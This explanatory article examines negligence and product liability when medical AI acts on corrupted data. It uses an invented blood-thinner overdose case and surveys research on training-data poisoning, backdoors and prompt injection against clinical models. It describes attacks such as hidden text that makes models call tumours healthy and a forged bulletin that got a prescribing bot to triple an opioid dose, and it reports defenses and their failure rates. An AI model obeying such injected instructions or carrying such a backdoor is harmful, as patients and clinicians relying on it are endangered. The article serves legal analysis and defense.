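# Who is legally responsible when a medical AI decision rests on corrupted data

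## The parties, the legal terms and an example case

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend drug doses, read scans and decide which patients need attention first. Each recommendation depends on data that other people measured, recorded and sent, and wrong data can produce a wrong recommendation even when the software runs as its maker intended. If a clinician acts on that recommendation and a patient is harmed, somebody may owe the patient compensation. In the United States and the European Union, the rules on who owes it come mainly from negligence law, which covers carelessness, and product liability law, which covers defective goods. Both are much older than medical AI, and lawyers are still working out how they apply when the cause is a corrupted input, meaning data that an attack or accident has made wrong, whether it was used to train the AI system or to run it.

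### The altered-result case

In the altered-result case, which is invented, a patient in an American hospital needs a blood thinner that leaves the body mostly through the kidneys. Failing kidneys clear the drug slowly, so it builds up in the blood, and doctors give such patients a smaller dose. The hospital laboratory measures the patient's creatinine, a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys work badly, and records 3.0 milligrams per deciliter, a sign of severe impairment. An intruder who has broken into the feed that carries results from the laboratory to a cloud-based dosing tool changes the 3.0 to 1.0.

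A creatinine of 1.0 is normal for most adults, so nothing on the screen looks odd. The tool recommends the full dose, twice what it would have recommended for a reading of 3.0. The physician approves it. Two days later the patient has a severe bleed and survives with a lasting disability. Medical bills, future care, lost earnings and pain come to $2,000,000. The laboratory's own system still holds the true result.

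The sum is within the range real defendants pay. In *Connecticut practice settles EHR-related malpractice lawsuit for $2M*, Jercich describes a couple who asked for genetic testing during a pregnancy and never got it. Their lawyer suspected the practice's new electronic record system, which had been causing problems with access to laboratory results.

Two variants of the case have the same injury but different causes. In the unit-error variant, the corruption comes from a technician's mistake rather than an intruder. The laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per liter and the tool requires milligrams per deciliter, but the technician setting up the feed entered the wrong conversion factor. A result of 265 micromoles per liter, which equals 3.0 milligrams per deciliter, reaches the tool as 1.0. In the poisoned-model variant, the tool receives the correct 3.0, but the vendor trained its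 model partly on a public dataset in which someone had planted false dosing records. The model learned from those records to recommend full doses for patients like this one. Planting harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning.

### Five possible defendants

The clinician is the physician who approved the dose. The hospital employs that physician, chose the tool and runs the laboratory. The vendor developed the dosing tool and sells access to it. The attacker altered the number and is plainly the most blameworthy party, but is often the hardest to find and the least able to pay.

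The remaining party is the data custodian, meaning whoever stores, transmits or supplies the data. In the altered-result case, this is the records company that carries the feed under a contract with the hospital. In the poisoned-model variant, the curator of the public dataset is also a custodian. Many hospitals run their own feeds and so are custodians too, which means the same patient can bring two separate complaints against them, one about the care and one about the data. Custodians sometimes pay compensation. Relias Media's *Lawsuit settlement shows labs can be liable for patient injury* describes a California laboratory that agreed to pay $2.5 million after a faulty test missed a rare immune disease in a two-year-old boy, who died.

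How to divide liability among these parties was a political dispute in late 2026. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, and that "right now it's the health system." The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants that changed. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an AMA brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities, because the AMA holds that physicians don't control much of how these tools are built and deployed.

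Later the same month, the AMA called for legislation to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it still injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that one of the AMA's worries is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. That situation is close to the altered-result case. Courts do not have to follow the AMA's lobbying position, but it identifies the fact the physician's case is likely to depend on, which is whether the physician could realistically have checked the number.

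### Negligence and its four elements

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Most medical lawsuits are based on the tort of negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury amounts to damage the law compensates. The patient must prove that each of these elements is more likely than not to be true, or the claim fails.

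It is easy to establish that the physician and the hospital owed the patient a duty, because they took the patient on, but harder to establish this for a company that had no direct contact with the patient. The American Pharmacists Association's *Court rejects liability of health information technology firm for alleged antibiotic overdose* describes a suit that failed on this question. The patient argued that the software firm could have built in safeguards against a wrong dose. The court answered that being able to add safeguards does not create a duty to add them, and that the patient had identified no specific standard the firm had to meet. Neither the firm's stated purpose of increasing safety nor its alleged knowledge that prescribers sometimes make careless mistakes changed the result. A patient suing the vendor or the records company in the altered-result case would want to cite a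 specific standard, such as a recognized security standard for laboratory feeds.

Breach means failing to act as a reasonably careful person in the defendant's position would have. Physicians are compared with competent members of the same specialty, and expert witnesses usually testify about what those members would have done. The expert need not understand software. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) describes a suit over a program that had recommended a harmful combination of two drugs. The trial judge refused to let a cardiologist who was not a software expert criticize the program for that reason. An appeals court reversed, holding that the judge had wrongly focused on how the program operated when the issue was the drug combination it recommended.

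That ruling would let a kidney specialist tell a jury that the full dose was dangerous for this patient. The testimony would be of limited help, because the full dose was correct for the 1.0 on the screen. The real complaint against the physician is about input verification, which means checking that data is authentic, unaltered and plausible before anyone relies on it. The patient has to persuade the jury that a competent physician would have checked whether the 1.0 was right.

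To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The intruder's deliberate act makes the second part easier to dispute, because every other defendant can argue that a criminal caused the bleed, an argument that isn't available in the unit-error variant.

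Damage is easy to show when the loss is $2,000,000, but the need to show it rules out many complaints about bad data. ECRI's *Minnesota Court* (2018) reports on a woman who found that her clinic's file listed illnesses she had never had, appointments she had never made and medications she had never taken. The Minnesota court of appeals held that inaccurate records are not a compensable injury in themselves. If a pharmacist had caught the overdose before the patient in the altered-result case took the first tablet, the patient would have had no negligence claim worth bringing, however poor the security of the feed.

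Under vicarious liability, an employer is also liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The physician in the altered-result case is a hospital employee, so if the physician was negligent, the patient can collect from the hospital. Many American hospital physicians are independent contractors, in which case the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the physician as its own. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence. If the hospital installed the dosing tool without testing it, it may be liable for that decision even if a jury clears the physician.

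### Defective products

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In its strict form, the maker must pay for harm the defect causes even if the maker took every possible care. US law recognizes three kinds of defect, and the dosing tool could in principle have any of them.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. One would exist if every copy of the tool was meant to compare a new result with the patient's earlier ones, but a faulty installation left out that step at this hospital alone. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, such as accepting any number without checking who sent it, and every copy of the tool has it. Most states require a patient who alleges a design defect to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, for example when the manual doesn't mention that the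 tool cannot detect an altered result.

The poisoned-model variant is hard to classify under this scheme. It suggests a design defect because every copy of the model has the flaw, but also a manufacturing defect because the vendor never planned the flaw.

*Lowe v. Cerner* is the leading American example of a design claim over hospital software. Cerner sold a system through which hospital staff enter medical orders, and a grandmother sued for $50 million on behalf of her grandson. She claimed that the system's screens led physicians to believe they had scheduled an order when they had not. A trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial. MedCity News' *Federal court says Cerner may be on the hook* (2022) reports that a federal appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one, holding that a jury could reasonably find two design defects. The appeals court did not decide whether Cerner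 was liable.

Plaintiffs often fail before they get that far. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Mello and Guha (2024), found that courts are reluctant to apply product liability to software at all because it is not a tangible object.

### Regulation and criminal law

Regulators act mostly before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether certain medical software may be sold and on what conditions, but these decisions do not compensate injured patients. The FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, as Bettelheim notes, and much of the AI in health care does not. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows with Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025) gives the example of AI tools that transcribe clinical conversations, which currently fall outside the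 definition. An error in such a transcript could corrupt another tool's input without any regulator having reviewed the transcription tool.

The state brings criminal cases. Prosecutors could charge the intruder and would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They would be seeking punishment, and a conviction is unlikely to produce $2,000,000.

All three systems can apply to the same event, with different results. A jury in a civil suit may find the hospital negligent after a criminal court has convicted the intruder. A vendor that met every FDA requirement may still face a tort claim, although federal law bars some state claims over devices the FDA has reviewed.

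### How few cases courts have decided

Courts have had few chances to apply these legal concepts to medical AI. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software. That count dates from February 2024 and includes injuries outside health care and injuries from ordinary software, so fewer than 51 of the decisions concerned medical AI.

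The medical cases fell into three groups. One group concerned software that manages care or resources, as in *Lowe* and in a suit alleging that an Atlanta hospital failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Another concerned software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, an error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a lethal dose of morphine. The case is a fair parallel to the unit-error variant because a person introduced the mistake and a machine carried it out.

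The altered-result case belongs with the third group, in which clinicians consult software before deciding on care. The main example in that group is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama, 2023). A heart-screening program returned a result of "normal" for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The claim that the physicians should have scrutinized the result, or reached the right answer on their own, went forward to trial. The ordinary negligence claim against the developer did not, because the developer's license left final decisions to physicians and the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson* in suggesting that contract terms may be a useful defense for vendors, and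 that marketing should make clear that AI tools do not replace independent medical judgment.

Unlike the HeartWise program, which gave the wrong answer about a real patient's heart, the dosing tool gave the right answer for a false number. None of the cases Mello and Guha describe in the brief is about tampered data, and civil rulings on corrupted inputs to medical AI are still hard to find.

In the 51 decisions, courts appear not to distinguish AI from traditional software, so the older software cases are likely to serve as precedents for such a claim. Plaintiffs also struggle when they can show only that software produced an error, not how or why. The patient in the altered-result case is better placed than most because a jury can compare the laboratory's 3.0 with the tool's 1.0 without anyone examining the model's internals, a comparison that isn't available to a patient harmed by the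 poisoned model.

*Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* analyzes 46 helpline calls in which physicians asked Canada's main medical defense organization for advice about AI between March 2023 and February 2025. That number is low, given that the organization serves about 95% of the country's practicing physicians. In *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*, Small (July 2026) covers what was reportedly the first lawsuit over a chatbot's health advice. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT called his symptoms harmless before he went to the hospital with a blood clot in the lung. He received the advice directly from the software, without a clinician, and the reported complaint concerns the advice itself, with no suggestion of tampering.

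Precedent is scarce partly because injury claims often settle privately, which leaves no judicial opinion for later courts to follow. *EHR Issues Arising in ED Malpractice Lawsuits* (2020) reports that one malpractice insurer counted 216 claims, closed between 2010 and 2018, in which electronic health records had contributed to an injury. Bad data was harming patients and costing insurers money well before AI tools began using it.

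## How medical AI inputs become corrupted and which checks catch it

In the altered-result case, the number changed on its way from the laboratory to the dosing tool. Medical data can go wrong at many other points, from the records that trained the model to the letter that an AI system summarizes for a doctor. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates intentional failures, in which somebody is working against the system, from unintentional ones, in which the system's output is formally correct but unsafe. The unit-error variant is an unintentional failure because the tool correctly calculates the dose from a wrong number.

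Most of the evidence on deliberate attacks comes from experiments. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) reported that attacks on AI systems had until then occurred mostly in research settings. The medical attacks described below are still demonstrations. The well-documented injuries to patients come from accidental causes, such as faulty sensors.

### Training data

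A model that learns dosing from past records also learns the errors in them. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers poisoned a dataset used to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, adding malicious records at a rate of 8%. The recommended dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. An 8% share is a lot to add unnoticed, but later experiments needed far less.

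In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. NYU Langone, the team's medical center, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8% while scores on standard tests stayed the same. A vendor that relied on those tests would have had no reason to suspect the model.

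In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest about twenty times the size of the smallest, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, although these were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This is evidence against the earlier view that bigger models are safer. They had seemed safer because poisoning even a tiny percentage of a very large training set can take a lot of text.

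The models in that experiment weren't medical, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish, which any clinician would notice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would teach a model a subtle dosing error. But it weakens one excuse a vendor might offer, that a huge training set dilutes poisoned documents until they are harmless.

Backdoors in medical models can be much harder to detect. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on models that read clinical notes. The attack succeeded 90% of the time when the trigger was present, and the models stayed accurate on clean records. *BAPLe++* (2026) explains that standard validation misses such attacks because it uses only clean data, so the trigger never appears. The attacker could be a contractor that a hospital or vendor hires to adapt a model, or a stranger who posts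 a ready-made component in a public repository.

The physician and the hospital see only an ordinary recommendation from a model that has passed its tests. The dataset's curator could have checked who contributed the records, and the vendor could have examined the records before training. In the poisoned-model variant, the vendor could also have tested the model on patients with failing kidneys, which would probably have exposed the problem because that model needs no trigger.

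### Blood samples and sensors

Data is sometimes wrong before it reaches a computer. If a nurse draws blood from an intravenous line, or just downstream of one, fluid from the line can dilute the sample and make the patient look anemic. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, trained software to recognize this contamination and ran it on a year of results from two US institutions. About 2% of the inpatient blood counts it could assess (9,767 results) looked contaminated. The laboratories had reported a number for every one of them, with no comment attached.

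Some doctors acted on those numbers. The team identified 2,376 red-cell transfusions that were potentially unnecessary. Expert reviewers checked 165 of them and agreed with the team on 96%. A unit of red cells costs about $210, so at one unit per transfusion the blood alone cost roughly $500,000. The clinician sees a low but believable count, so the laboratory, which has the patient's earlier results, and the nurse, who knows where the needle went in, are better placed to notice the error.

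A sample can also carry the wrong patient's name. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* gives an estimate of about one in 1,000 samples, and calls it a likely undercount because staff often don't report these errors. An AI tool that uses laboratory results as input also takes in these errors.

The most serious documented harm came from Abbott Diabetes Care glucose sensors, some of which gave readings lower than the true level. A person who trusts a falsely low reading may eat more sugar than is safe or skip insulin. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem as of January 7, 2026. About 3 million sensors were affected, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths*, which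 was written when the count was just over 700 injuries. About 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States.

These reports don't prove that a false reading caused each injury. The sensors are not AI, but they are a good model for accidental corruption of an AI's input because they can send readings automatically to other devices, and some patients use them with connected insulin delivery. A dosing program that received a false reading would work as designed and give the wrong amount. The sensor's maker could have found the fault by testing, but the patient could have found it only by noticing that the reading didn't fit the symptoms or by measuring again with another device.

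### Images and video

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in ways people can't see, so that a model misreads it. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of an attacker adding noise to an X-ray so that the model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. More recent attacks on image models often use prompt injection, in which text hidden in the material acts as an instruction to the AI.

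*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested 594 such attacks on four models, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The hidden text directed the model to describe the organ as healthy. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions in unaltered images and 89% under attack, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 17% and 57%. Some of the text was so faint or small that a person would probably miss it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that outside imaging centers often send scans to hospitals on unprotected discs, so the center that made the disc and the hospital that loaded it both had custody of the scans and could have noticed a change.

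In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 surgical video clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or finding polyps. False text shown throughout the clip cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. Text that imitated ordinary device information also misled some of the models in bleeding detection.

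They think the most likely point of attack is the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model. A surgeon whose monitor takes its picture directly from the endoscope might therefore see a clean image while the model receives an altered one. Whoever runs the connection would be the party able to detect the change. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments, so the exact percentages may not hold for what a hospital can buy in late 2026.

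### Documents the AI reads

Hospitals also use language models to summarize patient records, and any document in a record can carry an injected instruction. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 50 discharge letters, which hospitals write when a patient goes home. In one version, the instructions made the model reassure the reader and leave out diagnoses. The summary of one letter that described a kidney cancer contained only general reassurance.

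Two physicians then judged a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses. This bears on what a court can expect of a clinician. An omission is harder for a careful reader to notice than a wrong statement, because the remaining text looks normal. A physician who opened the original letter could have found the cancer, but hospitals buy summarizing tools so that physicians don't have to read every letter.

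*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that talk to patients. Across 12 invented medical situations, injected text produced unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without it. The three models in the main experiment were small and cheap. In a follow-up with the leading models of late 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that the better models could also be manipulated.

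A commercial product failed a similar test in 2026. Utah had approved a program in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* calls it the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, manipulated Doctronic's system into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), the researchers used a fabricated regulatory bulletin.

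Doctronic and the state responded that Mindgard had tested the company's public chatbot. The company also told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text doesn't authorize a prescription. The Utah program bars the software from renewing controlled substances or changing a treatment plan, so a tripled opioid dose should not have gone through. If that account is right, the limits around the model protect patients. The model itself accepted a forged document, and Doctronic was best placed to prevent that because it decides what its software may treat as an official source.

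### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature is the most direct defense against tampering in transit. The laboratory's computer uses a secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from the result, the unit, the patient's identity and the time. The dosing tool uses the corresponding public key to check that the signature matches the data. If an intruder changes even one digit, the check fails. In the altered-result case, the tool would have received a 1.0 with a signature made for a 3.0, and it could have stopped without calculating a dose.

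Checking a result's digital signature catches practically any change made after signing, even if the false value looks normal, provided the intruder hasn't stolen the key. The drawbacks are mostly practical. The laboratory's system and the tool must both support signatures, somebody has to manage the keys, and an expired key could block a true result that a doctor needs urgently.

A valid signature shows only that the data hasn't changed since the laboratory signed it, so a wrong result from a diluted blood sample would still have a valid signature. In the unit-error variant, if the laboratory signed "265 micromoles per liter" and the feed then converted the number, the signature check would fail on every result, correct or not. The hospital would have to move the conversion into the tool. The technician's conversion factor would then be unnecessary, but the tool's own factor could still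 be wrong.

A provenance record shows where data came from and who changed it. A vendor can use it to trace suspicious training data to whoever contributed it. In the poisoned-model variant, this would help only if somebody examined the provenance record, because data that was already false when the curator accepted it would also carry a valid signature. Provenance records can also serve later as evidence of what went wrong.

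### Range and trend checks

A range check rejects values outside set limits. It would not have stopped the altered result, since 1.0 is normal, but it works better against crude mistakes. If the technician in the unit-error variant had skipped the conversion, the tool would have received a creatinine of 265 milligrams per deciliter. That value is impossible in a living patient, so even a loose limit would have caught it.

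A trend check, which laboratories call a delta check, compares a result with the same patient's previous one. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, define the change as

change (%) = (current result − previous result) ÷ previous result × 100

Using a year of inpatient results from a hospital in Barcelona, they set the limits for creatinine at a fall of 25% and a rise of 40%. Suppose the patient in the altered-result case had also measured 3.0 three days earlier. The change to 1.0 would be (1.0 − 3.0) ÷ 3.0 × 100, a fall of about 67%, which is far outside the limits. The unit-error variant would trigger the same alarm if the earlier result had reached the tool correctly. If the earlier result had come through the same faulty feed, it would also be a third of its true value, and the trend would look steady.

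They then applied the limits to 43 real erroneous reports, from contaminated or mislabeled samples. Creatinine alone flagged 25 of them, and a combination of five tests flagged all 43. That perfect score probably overstates how well the combination detects errors, because the sample included only errors that the laboratory's staff had already caught with their existing procedure.

Trend checks also create a lot of work. The limits were set so that about 10% of results for each test would fall outside them. The hospital had 26,570 creatinine results with an earlier value to compare, so creatinine alone would have raised about seven alarms a day. The check could not be applied to the 37% of creatinine results that had no earlier value. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro cite estimates that even among laboratories with automatic result checking, only 25% to 40% use trend checks.

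The location of a check matters as much as its limits. In the altered-result case, a trend check inside the laboratory would have passed the true value of 3.0, because the intruder changed it afterward. Only a check at the dosing tool, or between the feed and the tool, could have caught the false 1.0. Product liability law governs whether a vendor that omits such a check has sold a defective product.

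Software that looks at several tests together can do better than fixed limits, but many of its alarms can be false because errors are rare. Suppose one sample in 1,000 carries the wrong name, and a check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 samples, it would find 90 of the 100 mislabeled ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a study of mislabeled samples in which the share of alarms that were real ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on how sensitive the researchers made the software.

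Maucione and colleagues set their software to keep false alarms low. About 81% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 35% to 40% of the contaminated samples. It also needed the patient's next blood count to detect contamination, so a hospital could use it to audit past transfusions but not to prevent one.

### Comparison with a second source

Comparing the altered result with the laboratory's own system, which still held the 3.0, would have exposed the change. The tool could make that comparison automatically, over a separate connection, each time it was about to recommend a high-risk drug. A physician could make it by opening the laboratory record, although few would have a reason to when the number on the screen is normal. The FDA recall notice similarly advises patients to use a blood glucose meter before making treatment decisions when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms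 or expectations.

A related test can also serve as the second source. Failing kidneys usually raise urea as well as creatinine, so an intruder who changed only the creatinine would leave a mismatch. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes an experiment with two tests used in diabetes, one for current blood sugar and one for its average over several months. The researchers altered some results and tested whether software and laboratory experts could find them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the software scored 0.79 and the best expert 0.73. A busy physician would probably do worse than these experts, who knew they were looking for errors.

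### Screening the output

Some checks examine the model's output rather than its input. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, and by the figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 81.3% of its flags were correct. They report that the screen runs on consumer hardware. It would be useful against a poisoned model that makes false general claims, but it would have passed the recommendation in the altered-result case, because a full dose is appropriate for a patient with a creatinine of 1.0.

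Vendors increasingly use a second AI model to review the first one's work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six such reviewers on 416 runs in which an AI agent handled a task in a patient record and the researcher had inserted one error, such as a tenfold dose change, swapped units or a skipped laboratory check. When the reviewers had only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from runs whose error left the answer unchanged. When they also had the agent's steps and the data it retrieved from the record, false alarms fell to about 7%, and they flagged the faulty runs with unchanged answers about 80 percentage points more often than the correct runs.

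Adding a rule-based program with access to the full record raised detection to 97% of the inserted errors. A hospital would probably catch a smaller share, because Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly by whether they satisfied a rule-based checker, and real errors are less tidy than inserted ones. The reviewers also treat the record as true, so they will approve the full dose if the record contains the 1.0, but have a good chance of stopping it if the record contains the laboratory's 3.0.

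Hauke and colleagues used software that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, then had another model check that text for signs of manipulation. For the summaries with missing diagnoses, this caught 49 of 50 manipulated letters when the instruction was hidden one way and 45 of 50 when it was hidden another way. Checking only the answers caught two and one, respectively. There were at most two false alarms in 50 clean letters.

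The internal check can miss most attacks. When the hidden instruction was to recommend a particular drug, the stealthier version worked in all 50 cases, and the check caught only seven. The check also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital usually lacks when it rents a model over the internet, so in practice the vendor would have to run it.

### Making the model harder to fool

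A vendor can also try to build a model that resists corrupted data. If the training data was poisoned, the vendor can try to find and remove the suspicious examples or retrain the model on clean ones. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. Musser and colleagues warn that fixing a vulnerability in an AI model may require costly retraining, make the model worse at its normal work, or be impossible. Researchers have built tools for finding backdoors, but *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that few are available in a form that a hospital's security team could install and use.

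Defenses against injected instructions are uneven too. Clusmann and colleagues tried instructing each model to behave ethically and, separately, having a second copy of the model supervise the first. Neither defense helped three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. Hauke and colleagues cite figures of 60% to 80% for filters that screen for injected text before it reaches the model, and up to 95% for more elaborate protections, but only against attack patterns the designers already knew.

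None of these measures would have helped the patient whose result was altered, because the model had no flaw that training could fix and the input contained no hidden instruction for a filter to find.

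## When a clinician is at fault for relying on the AI

The negligence claim against the physician in the altered-result case depends on whether a competent physician, seeing what this one saw, would have doubted the creatinine of 1.0. A bad outcome or a wrong decision does not by itself make a doctor liable.

### From medical custom to reasonable care

Price and colleagues (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, describe the American standard of care as roughly the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would provide with the resources available. Most states apply a national standard, though some give more weight to local practice. Courts have traditionally looked to what physicians customarily do to decide what the standard requires. A doctor who followed the profession's custom had usually met the standard, whereas in most other fields custom is only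 evidence, and a jury can find that a whole industry was careless.

The Washington Supreme Court made an exception in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Two eye doctors had not tested a young woman for glaucoma because the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, and she lost much of her sight. The court held the doctors negligent anyway because the test was cheap and harmless and could have prevented a grave injury. Most other states declined to follow the decision.

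In May 2024 the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, moved partly in the same direction with its restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements are summaries of the law that courts often consult. This one measures a physician against what similar providers would regard as competent in the same circumstances. Custom remains strong evidence of competence, but a jury may find that a common practice fell short. State courts can adopt or ignore the restatement, and it cannot override state statutes that define the standard of care by customary practice.

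The difference could matter in the altered-result case. Suppose every expert testifies that physicians don't open the laboratory's own system before approving a dose. Under a strict custom rule, that testimony would nearly defeat the claim against the physician. Under the restatement, the patient could argue that the habit dates from a time when laboratories sent results straight to doctors, and that competent physicians should have changed it once an outside company's feed and a dosing program came in between. The physician would still have a good defense, because the profession's view of competence remains the main measure.

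English law reached a similar position earlier. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces it through two cases. *Bolam* (1957) protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) requires that opinion to have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice that experts defend but cannot justify. Courts now rely heavily on national clinical guidelines. Following them is strong evidence of reasonable care, and a doctor who departs from them needs to explain why.

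When Price and colleagues wrote, no American court had directly decided how AI advice changes the standard of care, so they reasoned from a hypothetical migraine patient. The physician can prescribe the standard drug or a newer one that looks promising but can have severe side effects. A physician who prescribes the standard drug will usually escape liability, whatever the AI recommended, but one who prescribes the newer drug and injures the patient will probably be liable, even if the AI recommended it. The physician's safest course is therefore to use the AI only to confirm what standard practice already supports.

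They expect this to change as following AI advice becomes normal practice. A doctrine that protects physicians who follow a "respectable minority" of the profession could then cover those who accept an AI's unusual recommendation. The doctrine also protects doctors who keep to the older practice, so Price and colleagues think courts are unlikely to penalize anyone in the near future for ignoring AI.

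In the migraine example, the AI has true information about the patient. In the altered-result case it does not, and the full dose was standard care for someone with a creatinine of 1.0 but a serious error for someone with 3.0. Courts judge doctors on the facts they knew or should have known, so the doctor can claim the protection of standard care only if it was reasonable to believe the 1.0 result.

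### When a physician may trust someone else's data

A hospital could not function if every doctor repeated every measurement. American courts generally let a physician rely on a laboratory report, a device's display or a colleague's reading of a scan if competent physicians trust such sources and there is no reason to doubt this one. The parties usually dispute whether there was a reason for doubt.

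An English case, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, shows what can count as one. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. The monitor attached to it worked correctly, but blood in a vein carries less oxygen, so the readings were misleadingly low and the staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The baby became nearly blind. An X-ray had shown the catheter in the wrong place, and both the junior doctor and a more senior colleague missed it. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the senior doctor had been negligent. It cleared the junior doctor, who had asked the senior one to check the work. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the blindness.)

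*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) had the opposite outcome. Two patients were paralyzed after spinal injections in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anesthetic in disinfectant, and the court accepted that the disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. It found no negligence because nobody knew at the time that this could happen. Berz cites the case for the rule that English law doesn't impose liability for a risk that was beyond the knowledge of the time.

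That defense weakens as a risk becomes known. A physician in late 2026 can hardly argue that nobody has heard of hackers changing medical data. But the patient would need to show that the physician had a reason to suspect a particular creatinine result, not just that the physician knew tampering happens.

A physician may have reason to doubt a number if it conflicts with an earlier result or with the patient's condition, such as very low urine output. The number might also be impossible in a living patient, like a creatinine of 265 milligrams per deciliter, or the physician might have heard that its source was unreliable. After Abbott recalled its glucose sensors, a clinician who knew that a patient was wearing an affected one had much less excuse for changing an insulin dose on its reading alone. Berz notes that English courts also hold defendants to any special knowledge they have. A physician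 who sat on the hospital's computer security committee and knew of a break-in would have to act on it, even if colleagues could not have known.

The seriousness of the possible harm and the cost of checking matter too. American lawyers often express the trade-off with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

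where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose opening the laboratory record takes one minute of the physician's time, worth $4. With a loss of $2,000,000, the check is worthwhile if more than one order in 500,000 would otherwise end in an injury like this one.

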